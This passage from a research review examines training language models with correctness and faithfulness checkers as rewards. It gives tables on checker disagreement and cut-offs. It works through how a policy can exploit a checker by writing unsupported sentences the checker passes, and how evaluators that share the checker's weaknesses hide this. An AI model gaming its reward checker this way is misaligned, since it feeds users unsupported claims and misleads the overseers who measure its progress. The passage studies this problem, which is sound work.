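The team then used the model as a reward for training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with GRPO, both alone and together with a preference model that scored usefulness. They used GPT-4.1 to count the answers in which every sentence was correct.

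| Reward | Fully correct, of 94 hard search questions | Fully correct, of 100 questions from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 66 |
| Preference model for usefulness | 53 | 76 |
| Correctness model | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

Using both rewards gave the best results and, in comparisons with the untrained model, the most useful answers. On the hard questions, though, the correctness model alone added only two fully correct answers, and the differences between the trained policies are small enough to be due to chance. On the public dataset, it raised the number of fully correct answers from 66 to 84 but lowered the average share of correct sentences from 0.91 to 0.89, so the answers that still had errors must have had more of them.

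Ma and colleagues also did not train a policy on the faithfulness labels alone, so their results do not show that rewarding correctness works better than rewarding faithfulness.

### How far checkers disagree

Judging support is easier than judging truth, but checkers still disagree about it. Pham and colleagues ran three checkers on the same answers from the untrained Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows the share of sentences the model wrote itself that each checker rejected.

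| Questions | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck-Flan-T5 | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 15.3% | 17.4% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth | 7.7% | 13.7% | 6.4% |
| ClapNQ | 3.6% | 10.9% | 3.1% |
| ELI5 | 23.9% | 29.2% | 10.7% |

On ELI5, the highest error rate is nearly three times the lowest, so error rates from studies that use different checkers are not comparable, even when the model and questions are the same.

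The measured error rates also depend on the cut-off. Gemma-4-31B, the judge in the main experiment, gave 46% of sentences a probability of support below 0.001, but the researchers counted an error only when the probability fell below $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$. A less extreme cut-off would have produced much higher error rates for every policy. The researchers chose their cut-off because it best matched human labels on half of RAGTruth, then tested it on the other half. The judge's balanced accuracy there, the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences, was 81%, compared with 75% for the training checker and 50% for guessing.

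Errors of this size weaken the training signal even before a policy exploits them. Suppose a checker passes 90% of supported sentences and 40% of unsupported ones, a balanced accuracy of 75%. If the passages support 80% of a policy's sentences, the average reward is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$. Raising true support to 90% brings the reward to 0.85, so a ten-point gain in support increases the reward by only five points.

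Now suppose the policy leaves a fifth of its sentences unsupported but learns to write unsupported sentences that this checker passes 80% of the time. The reward rises to 0.88. By exploiting the checker, the policy gets a higher reward than it would have by halving its errors. This is the same over-optimisation that occurs with learned scores.

### When one checker both trains and evaluates

If the training checker also evaluates the policy, the gain from 0.80 to 0.88 looks like progress. A second checker would correct that impression, but only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness, and checkers often share weaknesses. Pham and colleagues sorted informative self-written sentences by how closely they resembled a sentence in the passages. The training checker passed 74.8% of the least similar third and 91.4% of the most similar third. MiniCheck-Flan-T5, which was not used in training,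 passed 73.3% and 89.2%. Some of this gap may reflect real errors in the less similar sentences. But a policy that stays close to the source's wording will score well with both checkers, which may be why DPO copied more even after training on pairs matched for copying.

A second checker can add little, as the Llama policy that wrote "A film was made" shows. MiniCheck-Flan-T5 accepted 99.8% of the policy's self-written sentences, the same as the training checker's score for the policy's answers. Both checkers were right, because the passages did support those sentences. The failure showed up in exact match, which measures whether an answer contains the requested facts.

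Evaluating a model with the checker used in training does not always exaggerate the improvement. Roit and colleagues' entailment classifier passed far more summaries than human raters did, but training raised its pass rate by 31 points and the raters' by 29. Without the human ratings, the researchers could not have known that the classifier greatly overestimated how many summaries were faithful but was nearly right about how much training had helped.
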